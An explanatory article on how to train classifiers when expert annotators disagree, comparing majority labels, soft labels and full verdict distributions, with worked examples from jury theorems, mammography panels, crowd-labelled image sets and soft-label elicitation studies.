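# Majority vote, soft labels or the full distribution of verdicts: choosing a training target when experts disagree

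## The three training targets a divided panel can supply

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a model learns from cases that people have already answered. A radiologist marks a spot on a scan as malignant or benign, or a lawyer files a letter under an area of law, and training adjusts the model until its outputs come close to those answers. The recorded answer is the case's label. For hard or important cases, developers often ask several experts about the same case, and the experts often disagree. The developers must then decide what the model should learn from the conflicting answers.

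When experts disagree, a model's developers have three main options. They can train it on only the answer with the most votes, on the share of experts behind each answer, or treat the whole spread of verdicts as the thing to predict. The choice affects how often the trained model is right and what an output such as "70% yes" means. That output could be the chance that yes is correct or a forecast of how many experts would say yes.

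Most of the research comes from language processing and image recognition, where the people who judge the cases are called annotators and are often paid crowd workers. But experts disagree too. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) used about 11,000 requests for legal help. An average of 5.5 practising lawyers had sorted each request into one or more of 33 areas of law. The lawyers' agreement was 0.454 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

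### One case, three targets

The running example is a panel of five experts who answer the same yes/no question. Each is right 70% of the time. On one case, three say yes and two say no. A training target for this case is easiest to write as a pair of probabilities, with yes first.

| Option | Target on the 3–2 case | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | (1, 0) | The winning answer |
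| Soft label | (0.6, 0.4) | The winning answer, with a record of how narrowly it won |
| Verdict distribution | yes, yes, yes, no, no | How the panel's verdicts fall, and sometimes whose they are |

The majority label is a hard label, which puts all the probability on one answer. A 3–2 case and a 5–0 case both become (1, 0), so the model can't learn from the labels that one of them was close. The soft label keeps the vote shares but not who cast each vote. The last row keeps the five verdicts separate, with each expert's identity attached if the dataset recorded it. *Bridging the Gap* (2025), a study of how to prompt language models to imitate human disagreement, uses almost the same three categories under the names aggregated hard, disaggregated soft and disaggregated hard labels.

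### Scoring a prediction against a target

A classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer, then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the score for yes is 0.85 higher than the score for no, the model outputs about 0.7 for yes and 0.3 for no. A user who needs a single answer takes the one with the higher probability.

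Training compares these probabilities with the target through a loss, a number that shrinks as the model improves. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For each answer, multiply the target's probability *p* by the natural logarithm of the model's probability *q*, add up the products and flip the sign:

loss = −Σ *p* ln *q*

Suppose the model outputs 0.7 for yes on the 3–2 case. Against the majority label, only the yes term counts, and the loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.357. Against the soft label, both terms count:

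−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) = 0.214 + 0.482 = 0.696

The second number is larger, but 0.7 is not a worse prediction under the soft label. With a target of (0.6, 0.4), no model can get the loss below 0.673, the entropy of the target, which measures how divided the panel is. The loss here exceeds that minimum by 0.023. This excess is the KL divergence between the panel's shares and the model's output, and it is zero only when the two match. With the majority label, the minimum loss is zero.

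The direction of the correction matters more than the size of the loss. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows that the slope of cross-entropy with respect to each raw score is the model's probability minus the target's. When the model gives yes a probability of 0.7, the slope under the majority label is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, so the next training step raises the score for yes and pushes the model towards certainty. Under the soft label the slope is 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1, so the next step lowers that score and pushes the probability towards 60%.

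That applies to one case in isolation, but a real model sees many similar cases. When the majority says yes on some of them and no on others, a model trained on majority labels will also tend to predict a probability short of certainty. That probability reflects how often the majority says yes, which is a different quantity from the share of experts who say yes.

### Soft labels and distribution matching

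In the simplest case, training on the five separate verdicts is equivalent to training on the soft label. Three of the verdicts each give a loss of 0.357 and two each give 1.204, so the average is 0.696, the same as for the soft label. Both losses are lowest when the model outputs 0.6. Kurniawan and colleagues note the equivalence in passing, and Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove it for votes drawn at random.

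Much of the literature does not distinguish soft labels from the full distribution of verdicts. For Kurniawan and colleagues, soft labelling means training a model to predict the full distribution of labels. The organisers of LeWiDi, a recurring public competition on learning from disagreement, use the term similarly. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) calls a task "soft-label prediction" when the answer is a distribution and the top choice is not scored.

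Soft labels and the full distribution serve different goals, and the goal determines what a developer may do to the vote shares. A developer who uses soft labels usually still wants one good answer per case, and treats the vote shares as a more detailed answer key. For example, *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) builds soft labels from a small pool of annotators and their self-reported confidence. It then tests whether the model's top answer improves, using ordinary single-answer scoring on cases where the annotators largely agreed and the true label is fairly certain.

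On that view, a developer may adjust the shares, or combine them with a single label, in any way that helps the model pick the right answer. Squaring both numbers and rescaling sharpens (0.6, 0.4) to about (0.69, 0.31), while adding one imaginary vote to each side flattens it to (0.57, 0.43). Averaging it with the majority label gives (0.8, 0.2). *Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari, Uma and colleagues, 2021) combines the two kinds of label by training a network to predict the single official label as its main task and the soft label as a side task, which lowers the penalty for errors on ambiguous items.

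Distribution matching trains a model to predict the spread of the panel's verdicts, so adjusting that spread before training is not legitimate. If three experts in five said yes, a model trained towards (0.8, 0.2) would learn something false about them. Success is also measured differently. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that metrics of this kind test whether a model's output matches the human distribution, but not whether decisions based on that output are any good.

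The practical gap can be small for a yes/no question, but it widens when experts give grades on an ordered scale. For one item in LeWiDi-2025, four annotators graded how far "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" mean the same thing, from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average is 1.25, a middling grade that nobody gave, and there is no most common grade because all four differ. The only faithful summary is the spread, with two low grades and two high. Scoring should also reflect the order of the grades, since a model that predicts 4 where an annotator said 5 has come closer than one that predicts −5. Plain cross-entropy does not account for this distance. Leonardelli and colleagues therefore score the ordered tasks by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and across how many grades, to turn the model's distribution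 into the panel's.

Vote shares also lose the identity of the voters. If the panel of five splits 3–2 on a hundred cases in a row, the soft label is (0.6, 0.4) every time, whether the same two experts always dissent because they belong to a different school or the dissenters change from case to case. Telling these two situations apart requires a model that predicts how each named expert votes. LeWiDi-2025 set this as a separate task, and researchers call the approach perspectivist. It works unevenly so far. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested several classes of such models on a large collection of datasets with ordered ratings. They found that the models generally do better on annotators who tend to agree with everyone else than on dissenters, whose votes are the reason for modelling individuals at all.

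### What the panel would say and what is correct

The choice of target depends on what the user wants to know. Some users want to predict how the panel's experts would vote on a case, while others want the correct answer and treat the experts' verdicts only as evidence for it.

In the running example, the vote share for yes differs from the probability that yes is correct, even if the experts, each right with probability 0.7, make their mistakes independently and yes and no are equally common beforehand. If the true answer is yes, the chance of this pattern of three yeses and two noes is 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.0309. If the true answer is no, it is 0.3³ × 0.7² = 0.0132. The ratio is 7 to 3, so yes is correct with probability 0.7, while the vote share is 0.6. On a 4–1 case the vote share is 0.8 and the probability of being correct is about 0.93. On a 5–0 case the vote share is the larger number, at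 1 compared with about 0.99. A model that outputs 0.7 on the 3–2 case therefore gives the correct probability of yes but overstates the vote share by ten percentage points.

These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption. Experts who trained together may all misread the same scan for the same reason, in which case the probability that a 5–0 vote is correct is much lower than 0.99.

The forecast of the panel is itself ambiguous, because "the panel" can mean these five people or experts like them. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works on annotator disagreement, defines the distribution to predict as the one the whole population of annotators would produce. Five verdicts are a small sample of that population, and another five experts could easily have split 4–1, which would have changed the 0.6 to 0.8.

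The reason the experts split determines which of the two questions makes sense. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, separates errors, such as slips of attention, from plausible variation, where people give their best judgement and still differ. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Kurniawan and colleagues likewise regard their lawyers' differing answers as valid readings that reflect different specialities and years of experience.

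Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Disagreement*, sort the causes of disagreement into errors and interface problems, vague labelling schemes, ambiguity, difficulty and subjectivity. Some of their cases come from bad categories. In one photo collection, people chose among eight overlapping categories, including "street", "inside city" and "tall building", and majorities put 26% of the official "street" photos under "inside city". When the eight categories were merged into three, the majority matched the official label 95% of the time. Ambiguity, by contrast, remains even with better instructions. When ten members of a linguistics faculty chose the part of speech for ten contested words, they disagreed on eight.

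Difficulty is the cause of disagreement most easily confused with ambiguity. People split over a tiny, blurred photo of an animal because they cannot see it well, but the animal is either a cat or a deer. The share of votes for "cat" is evidence about which it is, and a user will normally want to know that. When some readers find a remark sexist and others do not, there may be no fact beyond their verdicts, and the distribution of those verdicts is the most that a model could get right. The running example is a case of difficulty, because saying that each expert is right 70% of the time assumes that there is a right answer.

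Disagreements in real datasets have a mix of these causes. In OntoNotes, a standard corpus for working out which phrases in a text refer to the same thing, figures in the survey by Uma and colleagues attribute 25% of disagreements to annotator error, 31% to real ambiguity in the language and 43% to limits of the interface and the labelling scheme. Annotators can also disagree with themselves, and Xu and Jurgens cite work in which they answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A 3–2 split alone does not show which of these causes produced it. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) therefore avoids classing observed variation as wholly signal or wholly noise at the outset, which seems the sensible default. An outcome label, which is an answer supplied by later evidence independent of the panel, such as a biopsy, can settle the question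 where one exists.

### From one gold label to all the votes

For most of the field's history, developers assumed that each case had one correct "gold" label and that disagreement was error. Two or three experts labelled each item, and an adjudication step settled their differences. When cheap crowd labour replaced experts on large projects, voting replaced adjudication, sometimes with refinements such as Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights the votes accordingly. In 2008 Sheng and colleagues proposed training on the repeated labels themselves, and in 2015 Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement carries useful information. Peterson and colleagues showed in 2019 that an image classifier trained on human vote shares generalised better than one trained on single labels. In 2022 Plank gave the phenomenon its current name, human label variation,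 and urged dataset builders to release every annotator's label instead of the aggregate. In January 2026 Xu and Jurgens described a steady shift in what models predict, from the consensus to the individual annotator, then to groups and lately to whole distributions, though they added that few works yet model distributions. Everyday practice has changed less, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) still describes a single hard label per case as the more common approach, with majority or plurality voting as the standard way to get it.

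## Training on the majority label

### From votes to a label

To build majority labels, the developer only has to count the verdicts on each case. Neither the model nor the loss has to change.

Only a panel with an even number of experts can tie on a yes/no question, but with more possible answers an odd panel can tie too, as when five experts split 2–2–1 over three diagnoses. The simplest way to break a tie is to flip a coin, but this wastes an expert's vote. Four independent experts who are each right 70% of the time tie on 26% of cases. If coin flips settle those cases, the panel's label is right 78.4% of the time, the same as with three experts. Dropping the tied cases makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it removes some of the hardest cases from training, and the model will still meet cases like them in use. Asking one more expert costs more but adds information.

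The developer can also choose a threshold other than one half. Suppose that yes means the scan shows a tumour, and that a missed tumour does far more harm than a false alarm. The developer could then label a scan yes when at least two of five experts say yes. With the running example's panel, this rule would miss 3.1% of tumours instead of 16.3%, but it would mark 47.2% of healthy scans as tumours, up from 16.3%. If tumours and healthy scans are equally common, a scan with two yeses and three noes has a 30% chance of showing a tumour. The lower threshold is therefore better if a miss does more than 7/3 times as much harm as a false alarm.

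Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, tested such thresholds on 182 mammograms that 101 radiologists had read independently. On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women who had cancer and 33.6% of those who did not. The researchers drew groups of radiologists at random, tuned the threshold on half of the mammograms and tested it on the other half. Groups of five caught 86.1% of the cancers at about the same false-alarm rate as a single radiologist. With a different threshold, the groups caught about as many cancers as a single radiologist and cut the false-alarm rate to 22.6%.

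Lowering the threshold also changes what the label means. A yes now means that a case is worth acting on, given the harm from each kind of error, rather than that the panel's opinion was yes. If those harms change, the developer has to relabel the cases from the votes. Alternatively, the developer can keep the threshold at one half during labelling and act on lower probabilities from the trained model. This avoids relabelling when the harms change, but it relies on the model's probabilities, which majority training distorts.

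### Why voting helps

A majority of five is right when three, four or all five experts are right. If their errors are independent, the chance is a binomial sum:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If five experts are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, the probability that most of them are right is 10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵, or 83.7%. The 10 and the 5 count the ways to pick which three or which four experts are right. Three experts would give 78.4%, nine 90.1% and 51 over 99%.

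The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters err independently and all have the same probability of being right, above one half, then adding two voters to an odd-sized panel raises the majority's chance of being right, and that chance approaches certainty as the panel grows.

Expanding a panel from three experts to five raises the majority's accuracy from 78.4% to 83.7%. The two new experts can change the outcome only when the first three split two to one. They correct a wrong majority when one of the three was right and both new experts are right, which happens in 9.3% of cases. They overturn a correct majority when two of the three were right and both new experts are wrong, which happens in 4.0% of cases. The difference is the 5.3-point gain. At every panel size, adding two experts corrects wrong majorities more often than it overturns correct ones, as long as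 each expert is right more than half the time.

Majority voting also helps real readers, though less reliably than the formula suggests. In the mammography data, a plain majority caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the average reader, and it beat the best radiologist in the group. Wolf and colleagues found that the gains levelled off at about nine readers. Small panels may reduce only one kind of error. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spine X-rays, compared majorities of three to nine readers with the average reader. Majorities of every size did better on a score that combines both error types, but with three or five readers the improvement in sensitivity, the share of real abnormalities caught, was not statistically significant.

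### Weak experts and shared errors

When independent experts are each right less than half the time, Condorcet's argument reverses, and adding experts makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and a majority of 51 about 7%. Experts who do well overall can still be this weak on one kind of case. Suppose radiologists catch only 40% of a rare tumour and flag 10% of healthy scans. A large panel's majority would miss nearly every such tumour, even though about 40% of the panel would flag a typical scan with the tumour and only 10% a healthy one. Labelling a scan positive when at least 25% of the panel flags it would find most of the tumours. In general, according to Wolf and colleagues, a large enough panel reduces both misses and false alarms whenever the threshold lies between the experts' false-alarm rate and their catch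 rate.

Unequal skill among experts can also undo the benefit of a majority vote. If one expert is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time, so the label is less accurate than the best expert's own verdict. Developers can weight votes by each expert's estimated competence, which was slightly more accurate than an unweighted count in the mammography tests.

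Shared errors are harder to repair. Experts who vote in secret and never confer can still make the same mistakes, because the same things influence them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists three kinds of common influence: shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. One expert's error therefore makes it more likely that something misled them all.

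A small change to the running example shows how much shared errors reduce the majority's accuracy. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time on five cases in six and 20% of the time on the sixth, where the scan is misleading. Each expert is still right 70% of the time overall. The majority of five is right 94.2% of the time on the ordinary cases but only 5.8% of the time on the misleading ones. Its overall accuracy is 79.5%, compared with 83.7% for five independent experts. Adding experts makes the majority right more often on the ordinary cases and wrong more often on the misleading ones. However large the panel grows, its accuracy can't exceed five in six, or 83.3%, which is still lower than that of five independent experts.

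That ceiling follows from a more recent jury theorem, which doesn't assume that voters are competent on every case. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours, voters' errors are independent only once the circumstances they share are held fixed, and those circumstances are helpful more often than misleading. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the share of cases in which the circumstances point to the right answer, with neutral cases counted as half. According to the entry, Condorcet's conclusion that large groups are nearly certain to be right is untenable for almost any real decision. Past some panel size, a developer's money is therefore better spent on a different kind of evidence than on more votes.

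### What the model learns

A model trained on majority labels learns how often the majority says yes, which depends on the size of the panel. Suppose a thousand cases look alike to the model, and each expert independently has a 70% chance of saying yes to each case. With five experts, about 837 of the cases get the label yes, so the model learns to output 84%. With 51 experts, nearly all the cases get the label yes, so the model learns to output more than 99%, even though each expert is still only 70% likely to say yes.

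| Chance that one expert says yes | Learned from majorities of 5 | Learned from majorities of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 59% | 76% |
| 60% | 68% | 93% |
| 70% | 84% | over 99% |
| 80% | 94% | over 99% |

The model prefers the same answer as the panel grows, and only its confidence changes. Developers usually enlarge a panel to get better labels. This works, but it also makes the trained model a worse guide to how divided experts are. A user who sees 99% confidence can't tell whether nine in ten experts would agree or only seven in ten.

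Whether 84% is also too high as a chance of being correct depends on how the experts err. If they are independent and better than chance, a majority is more reliable than one expert, which partly justifies the higher figure. But on the misleading scans described above, each expert is wrong 80% of the time, so a model that can recognise such scans learns to give the wrong answer with 94% confidence from a panel of five and with near-certainty from a panel of 51.

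### Majorities and full votes in theory

In the theoretical paper *How many labelers do you have?* (2022, revised October 2026), Cheng, Asi and Duchi worked out what a model loses when it trains on majority labels instead of every vote. They start with deliberately simple assumptions about the experts.

Each case is a list of numbers *x*, such as measurements from a scan. All the experts share one linear rule, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a score *s*. A positive score means that the right answer is yes, and a score far from zero means that the case is easy. Each expert then votes with some noise:

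chance of saying yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

The link function converts a case's score into the chance that an expert votes yes, and it acts as the noise model. A score of zero gives a 50% chance of yes, and a score of 0.85 gives a 70% chance. Experts vote independently once the case is fixed, and each is more likely to be right than wrong on every case with a nonzero score, so Condorcet's conditions hold by assumption.

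The direction of the weight vector determines which cases the model labels yes, and its length determines how confident the predictions are. Doubling every weight doubles every score without changing any answer, so a predicted 70% chance of yes becomes 84.5%.

Cheng and colleagues fit the same logistic regression in two ways, once on all *m* votes per case and once on the majority label, with ties broken by a coin flip. They then study how the errors depend on *m* as the number of cases grows very large. For cases whose measurements follow a normal distribution, the errors scale as follows.

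| Noise model | Trained on | Variance of the learned direction | Length of the learned weights, relative to the true length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | All votes | Falls as 1/*m* | Correct |
| Correct | Majorities | Falls as 1/√*m* | Grows as √*m* |
| Wrong | All votes | Stops falling as *m* grows | Off by a factor that does not grow with *m* |
| Wrong | Majorities | Falls as 1/√*m* | Grows as √*m* |

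The variance measures how much the learned direction would change if the developer collected the data again. The table shows only the effect of adding experts, but the variance in every row also shrinks as the number of cases grows, and with enough cases every method finds the right direction. With a correct noise model, going from 5 experts to 20 cuts the variance to a quarter if the model trains on all the votes, but only to about half if it trains on majorities.

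Confidence grows because averaging the votes of *m* experts shrinks the random variation in the vote share in proportion to 1/√*m*, so as the panel grows, even a slight lean among the experts decides the majority more reliably. The probability of a majority yes therefore rises more steeply around the midpoint than the probability that one expert says yes, by a factor that grows as √*m*. Logistic regression can match the steeper curve only with larger weights. With five experts, the case that had a score of 0.85 behaves as if its score were 1.64.

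Variance falls more slowly for a related reason. A label helps locate the boundary only if it could have gone either way. With 51 experts, a case where each has a 70% chance of voting yes and a case where each has a 90% chance both get the label yes almost every time, so the labels reveal almost nothing about which case is closer to the boundary. Only cases within about 1/√*m* of an even split still carry useful information, and in the bell-curve setting they make up about 1/√*m* of the data. Individual votes on the other cases still vary, but the majority label discards that variation.

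### When the noise model is wrong

Real experts are unlikely to follow the logistic curve exactly. They may make careless errors on the easiest cases, or some may be far more accurate than others. In either case, a model trained on all the votes fits the wrong curve to every vote.

When the assumed curve doesn't match the true one, the variance of the estimated direction has two parts. One comes from the randomness of individual votes and shrinks as 1/*m*. The other comes from the mismatch, which affects every expert's votes, so adding experts doesn't reduce it. Once this second part dominates, more votes on each case barely reduce the variance.

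Majority labels avoid most of the problem. For a large panel, the majority on a clear case is the same whether each expert has an 85% or a 95% chance of being right, so errors in that part of the curve hardly matter. The experts' behaviour near the fifty-fifty point still matters, but a single number, the steepness of their average curve there, describes it well enough. The variance therefore keeps falling as 1/√*m* under a wide range of wrong noise models. Cheng and colleagues also proved that no method that uses only majority labels can achieve a faster rate.

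The case for the majority label is strongest when a developer has many votes per case, knows little about how the experts err and does not need meaningful probabilities. Training on majorities then gives a more dependable classifier than training on all the votes. The majority label can lose this advantage if the developer first estimates the noise curve, or each expert's reliability, from the votes themselves, because the theory then restores the 1/*m* rate for training on all of them.

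The size of the gap also depends on how many cases are close calls. Suppose the share of cases within a small distance ε of an even split shrinks as ε^β, so that a larger β means fewer close calls. The variance from majority training then scales as *m*^(−(2−β)/2). The bell-curve setting has β = 1, which gives the 1/√*m* in the table. When β is near zero, almost every case is close to a coin flip, and training on the majority label does nearly as well as training on all the votes. At β = 2, extra experts stop helping the majority-trained model, and above 2 they make it less stable, because the labels have so little noise that a straight boundary may separate the yeses from the noes perfectly. Logistic regression then has no finite solution, since scaling up the weights always lowers the loss further.

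### Recovering the votes from published majorities

A developer who knows the panel size and the noise model can, in principle, train on majority labels and shrink the model's confidence afterwards, although the right amount of shrinkage becomes harder to estimate as the panel grows. Cheng and colleagues prove that without that knowledge, no number of majority labels is enough to recover the experts' original uncertainty. For example, a majority label of yes on 84% of similar cases could equally come from five experts who each say yes 70% of the time, 51 who each say yes about 57% of the time, or a single expert who says yes 84% of the time.

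Many datasets provide only the final label, without the individual votes behind it. ImageNet, a photo collection long used to train and compare image classifiers, derives its labels from several people's answers, but its creators no longer have the individual votes. In a public set of skin-lesion images, biopsies confirmed the malignant cases and doctors labeled the benign ones by consensus, but the release doesn't record who disagreed.

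### Tests on real votes

Cheng and colleagues tested the theory on two collections of real votes, both from crowd workers rather than experts. One of them, BlueBirds, has 108 photographs, each of an indigo bunting or a blue grosbeak, and 39 workers labelled every one. The task is hard for untrained people. According to *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015), the workers' average error rate was 36.44%, compared with 50% for guessing.

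The team used an existing image network to turn each photo into 25 numbers, then fitted logistic regressions to those numbers using labels from one to 35 workers per photo. They repeated the procedure 100 times and always scored the models on photos held out from training. Both methods made fewer errors as workers were added, but training on all the votes gave significantly lower error and better calibration than training on the majority label.

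Cheng and colleagues counted an error whenever the model's answer differed from a worker's label, whether or not the model had named the right bird. They also measured calibration against the workers' vote shares, which majority training is bound to distort. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained on all the votes better predicts the workers' labels. It doesn't show which model identifies birds more accurately, and with workers this unreliable, that could be the model trained on the majority label.

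CIFAR-10H is a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each. The team turned its ten categories into ten yes/no questions, such as cat or not cat. On the full set, they saw little difference between training on the majority label and training on all the votes. More than 80% of the images had unanimous labels, and for those images the two targets are the same. They then kept only the 441 images on which at most 90% of the labellers agreed. On these, training on all the votes again gave lower error and better calibration.

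The theory had suggested a wider gap on less noisy problems, and the full set is much less noisy than the other. In practice, then, a gap requires some disagreement among the experts. A developer whose experts are unanimous on four cases in five can expect little benefit from keeping the individual votes, unless the errors that matter fall in the remaining fifth.

A third experiment used artificial labellers, so answers could be scored against a known truth. The team sampled noisy labels from a trained image network's output for the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10H comes. Training on all the labels beat both training on majority labels and more elaborate methods that estimate each labeller's reliability before settling on one answer. But the noise model was correct by construction, and this is the setting in which the theory most favours using every vote.

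### Limits of the theory

The theory covers linear models and yes/no answers, and it assumes many more cases than weights. Modern neural networks often have more weights than training cases and can fit their training labels perfectly. The formulas break down in that situation, which Cheng and colleagues leave to future work. Their own tests stretch the assumption, with about four photos per weight in BlueBirds and 11 in the CIFAR-10H subset, but the results still went in the predicted direction. The exact rates are therefore a weak guide to how a large network will behave. The growth of confidence with panel size depends on fewer assumptions, because any model flexible enough to learn how often the majority says yes will reproduce it.

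The assumption about the experts is the more serious one for a developer who wants correct answers. In this theory, the right answer is whatever the experts' shared rule gives without the noise. If radiologists trained in the same way all put too much weight on one feature of a scan, that mistake is part of the rule. More votes then help the model learn the mistaken rule more precisely, whether the developer trains on the majority or on every vote.

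## Training on soft labels

Majority labels train a model to give the majority answer a probability of 100% on every case, however close the vote was. With soft labels, the target for a 3–2 vote is 60%, and training on that case stops changing the model's output once it reaches 60%.

### Where training comes to rest

The difference comes from the slope of the loss, which is the model's probability minus the target's. Training stops changing a score when the two probabilities match.

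On a yes/no question, the model's output depends only on the gap between its scores for yes and no. In the 3–2 case with the soft label, the slope of the loss reaches zero at a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, where the model outputs 60% for yes. With the majority label, the slope is the model's probability of yes minus 1, which is negative at every finite gap, so every further training step widens the gap.

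The table shows this one case in isolation. The model starts at 50%, and each training step subtracts the slope from the gap.

| Training steps | Probability of yes, soft label | Probability of yes, majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 59.4% | 90.6% |
| 100 | 60.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 99.9% |

Under the majority label, each tenfold increase in steps adds about 2.3 to the gap, without limit. Conflicting labels on similar cases usually keep a real model's confidence below 100%, but a large network can fit each training case separately, and then the loss no longer limits its confidence. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared the two targets on three datasets in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. The loss on cases kept out of training began to rise earlier under majority labels, a sign of overfitting. On all three datasets, the best training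 settings they found also used more passes through the data for soft labels than for majority labels.

### Turning votes into probabilities

The simplest soft label is the raw vote share. It works well when a case has many votes from reliable people, but with a small panel it is often just a hard label. A 5–0 vote gives (1, 0), and the running example's panel is unanimous on 17% of cases. On those cases the score gap grows without limit, as it does under majority training.

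A developer can prevent this by adding a small count *a* to every possible answer. If *n* experts vote and *K* answers are possible, an answer with *v* votes gets the probability:

(*v* + *a*) / (*n* + *aK*)

With *a* = 1, a 5–0 vote becomes 6/7, or 86%. The right value of *a* depends on the number of possible answers. If two annotators choose the same category out of ten, *a* = 1 gives that category only 25%, while *a* = 0.1 gives it 70%.

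The added count matters most when the right answer may have received no votes. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*, found that this happened on 11% of the items in two of their three datasets, which had about five and 2.5 votes per item. Instead of adding a count, they applied softmax to the vote counts, so an answer with no votes gets a weight of e⁰ = 1 and keeps some probability.

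Compared with raw shares, softmax raised accuracy from 79.0% to 80.0% on labelling parts of speech in tweets and from 83.5% to 84.8% on LabelMe, the photo collection with overlapping street and city categories. On CIFAR-10H, with about 51 votes per photo, softmax lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 65.5%.

Softmax does badly with many votes because it depends on the difference between the counts and ignores their ratio. One CIFAR-10H photo shows a deer, but 33 people called it a dog, 13 a deer and 4 a horse. Deer got 26% of the votes, but softmax gives it a probability of about two in a billion, because dog's 20-vote lead makes dog e²⁰, or nearly half a billion, times as probable.

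A better reason to use softmax on a small panel is that softmax of the counts roughly estimates the chance that each answer is correct, assuming independent experts of fixed skill. If experts err independently and yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the odds that yes is correct depend only on the difference in votes, as they do under softmax. Each extra vote multiplies the odds by *r*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the chance that an expert is right. Softmax multiplies them by *e*, which is the correct factor when *r* is 73%. On the 3–2 case it therefore gives 73%, which is closer than the 60% vote share to the 70% chance that yes is correct for the running example's panel.

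A developer who can estimate each expert's reliability can compute that probability directly, using a method such as Dawid–Skene, and train on it as the soft label. In their 2021 survey, Uma and colleagues got their best soft-label results this way on a large, noisy dataset about references in text.

### Asking experts for more than a vote

Votes leave out each expert's own doubt. If all five experts are 51% sure of yes, they all vote yes, and the vote share is 100%. Asking each expert for a probability would show that the case is nearly even.

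In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 people about 1,000 small photos from CIFAR-10, most of which earlier annotators had disagreed on. Each person gave the most likely category with a probability, could add a second category with its own probability, and marked any categories that were definitely wrong. Any remaining probability is split equally among the other categories the person has not ruled out. For example, if someone gives truck 70% and automobile 20% and rules out the six animals, airplane and ship get 5% each. The final label is the average over everyone who saw the photo.

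Models trained on these labels from about six people per photo did nearly as well as models trained on votes from about 51. Their cross-entropy against held-out vote shares, where lower is better, was 1.37, compared with 1.33 for the models trained on votes and 2.03 for models trained on a single hard label per photo. Collins and colleagues did not report how often the models chose the right category, so the result concerns only the quality of the predicted probabilities.

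The method needs fewer people but doesn't save time. A full answer took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a simple vote, so six full answers took about twice as long as 51 votes. A quicker version may be enough. The researchers simulated people who picked their two most likely categories without giving probabilities, and split the label evenly between the two. The cross-entropy was 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full answers, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers estimated that six people could pick their two categories in 77 seconds per photo.

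*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* tested soft labels built from annotators' confidence and second choices on two datasets with only a few annotators per item. One contained 3,221 tweets labelled by their stance on COVID-19 vaccines, and the other contained 1,480 articles debunking false claims about the disease, sorted into ten topics. An annotator who was 70% sure of their first choice contributed 0.7 to that category and 0.3 to their second choice. If they named no second choice, the remaining 0.3 was split equally among the other categories.

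The scores below are F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned items, averaged over the categories on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training label | Vaccine tweets | Debunked claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| Hard label from confidence-weighted votes | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| Soft label from stated confidence | 73.7 | 71.1 |
| The same, with second choices | 74.5 | not collected |

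On the tweets, most of the improvement came from using confidence to choose the winning answer. Making the label soft added 0.6 points, and including second choices added another 0.8. On the debunked claims, making the label soft added 2.1 points. The test sets were small and the scores varied widely between test rounds, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The researchers also chose the scale for converting confidence ratings into probabilities because it gave the best classification results, so those results may be better than they would be on new data.

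Different people can also mean different things by "70% sure". The same study adjusted each annotator's stated confidence by how often other annotators agreed with them. This raised the score on tweets to 75.2 but lowered it to 70.4 on debunked claims, which had more categories and less overlap between annotators. Agreement is also a risky measure of reliability, because experts who share an error agree with one another, so the adjustment would give them more weight.

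### Vote shares beside a hard label

A developer who already has a trusted single label can keep it and train on vote shares as well. *Beyond Black & White* trained networks with a separate output for each, on top of shared layers. The training loss was the sum of the two outputs' errors, so the votes influenced the shared layers. Only the single-label output counted in testing.

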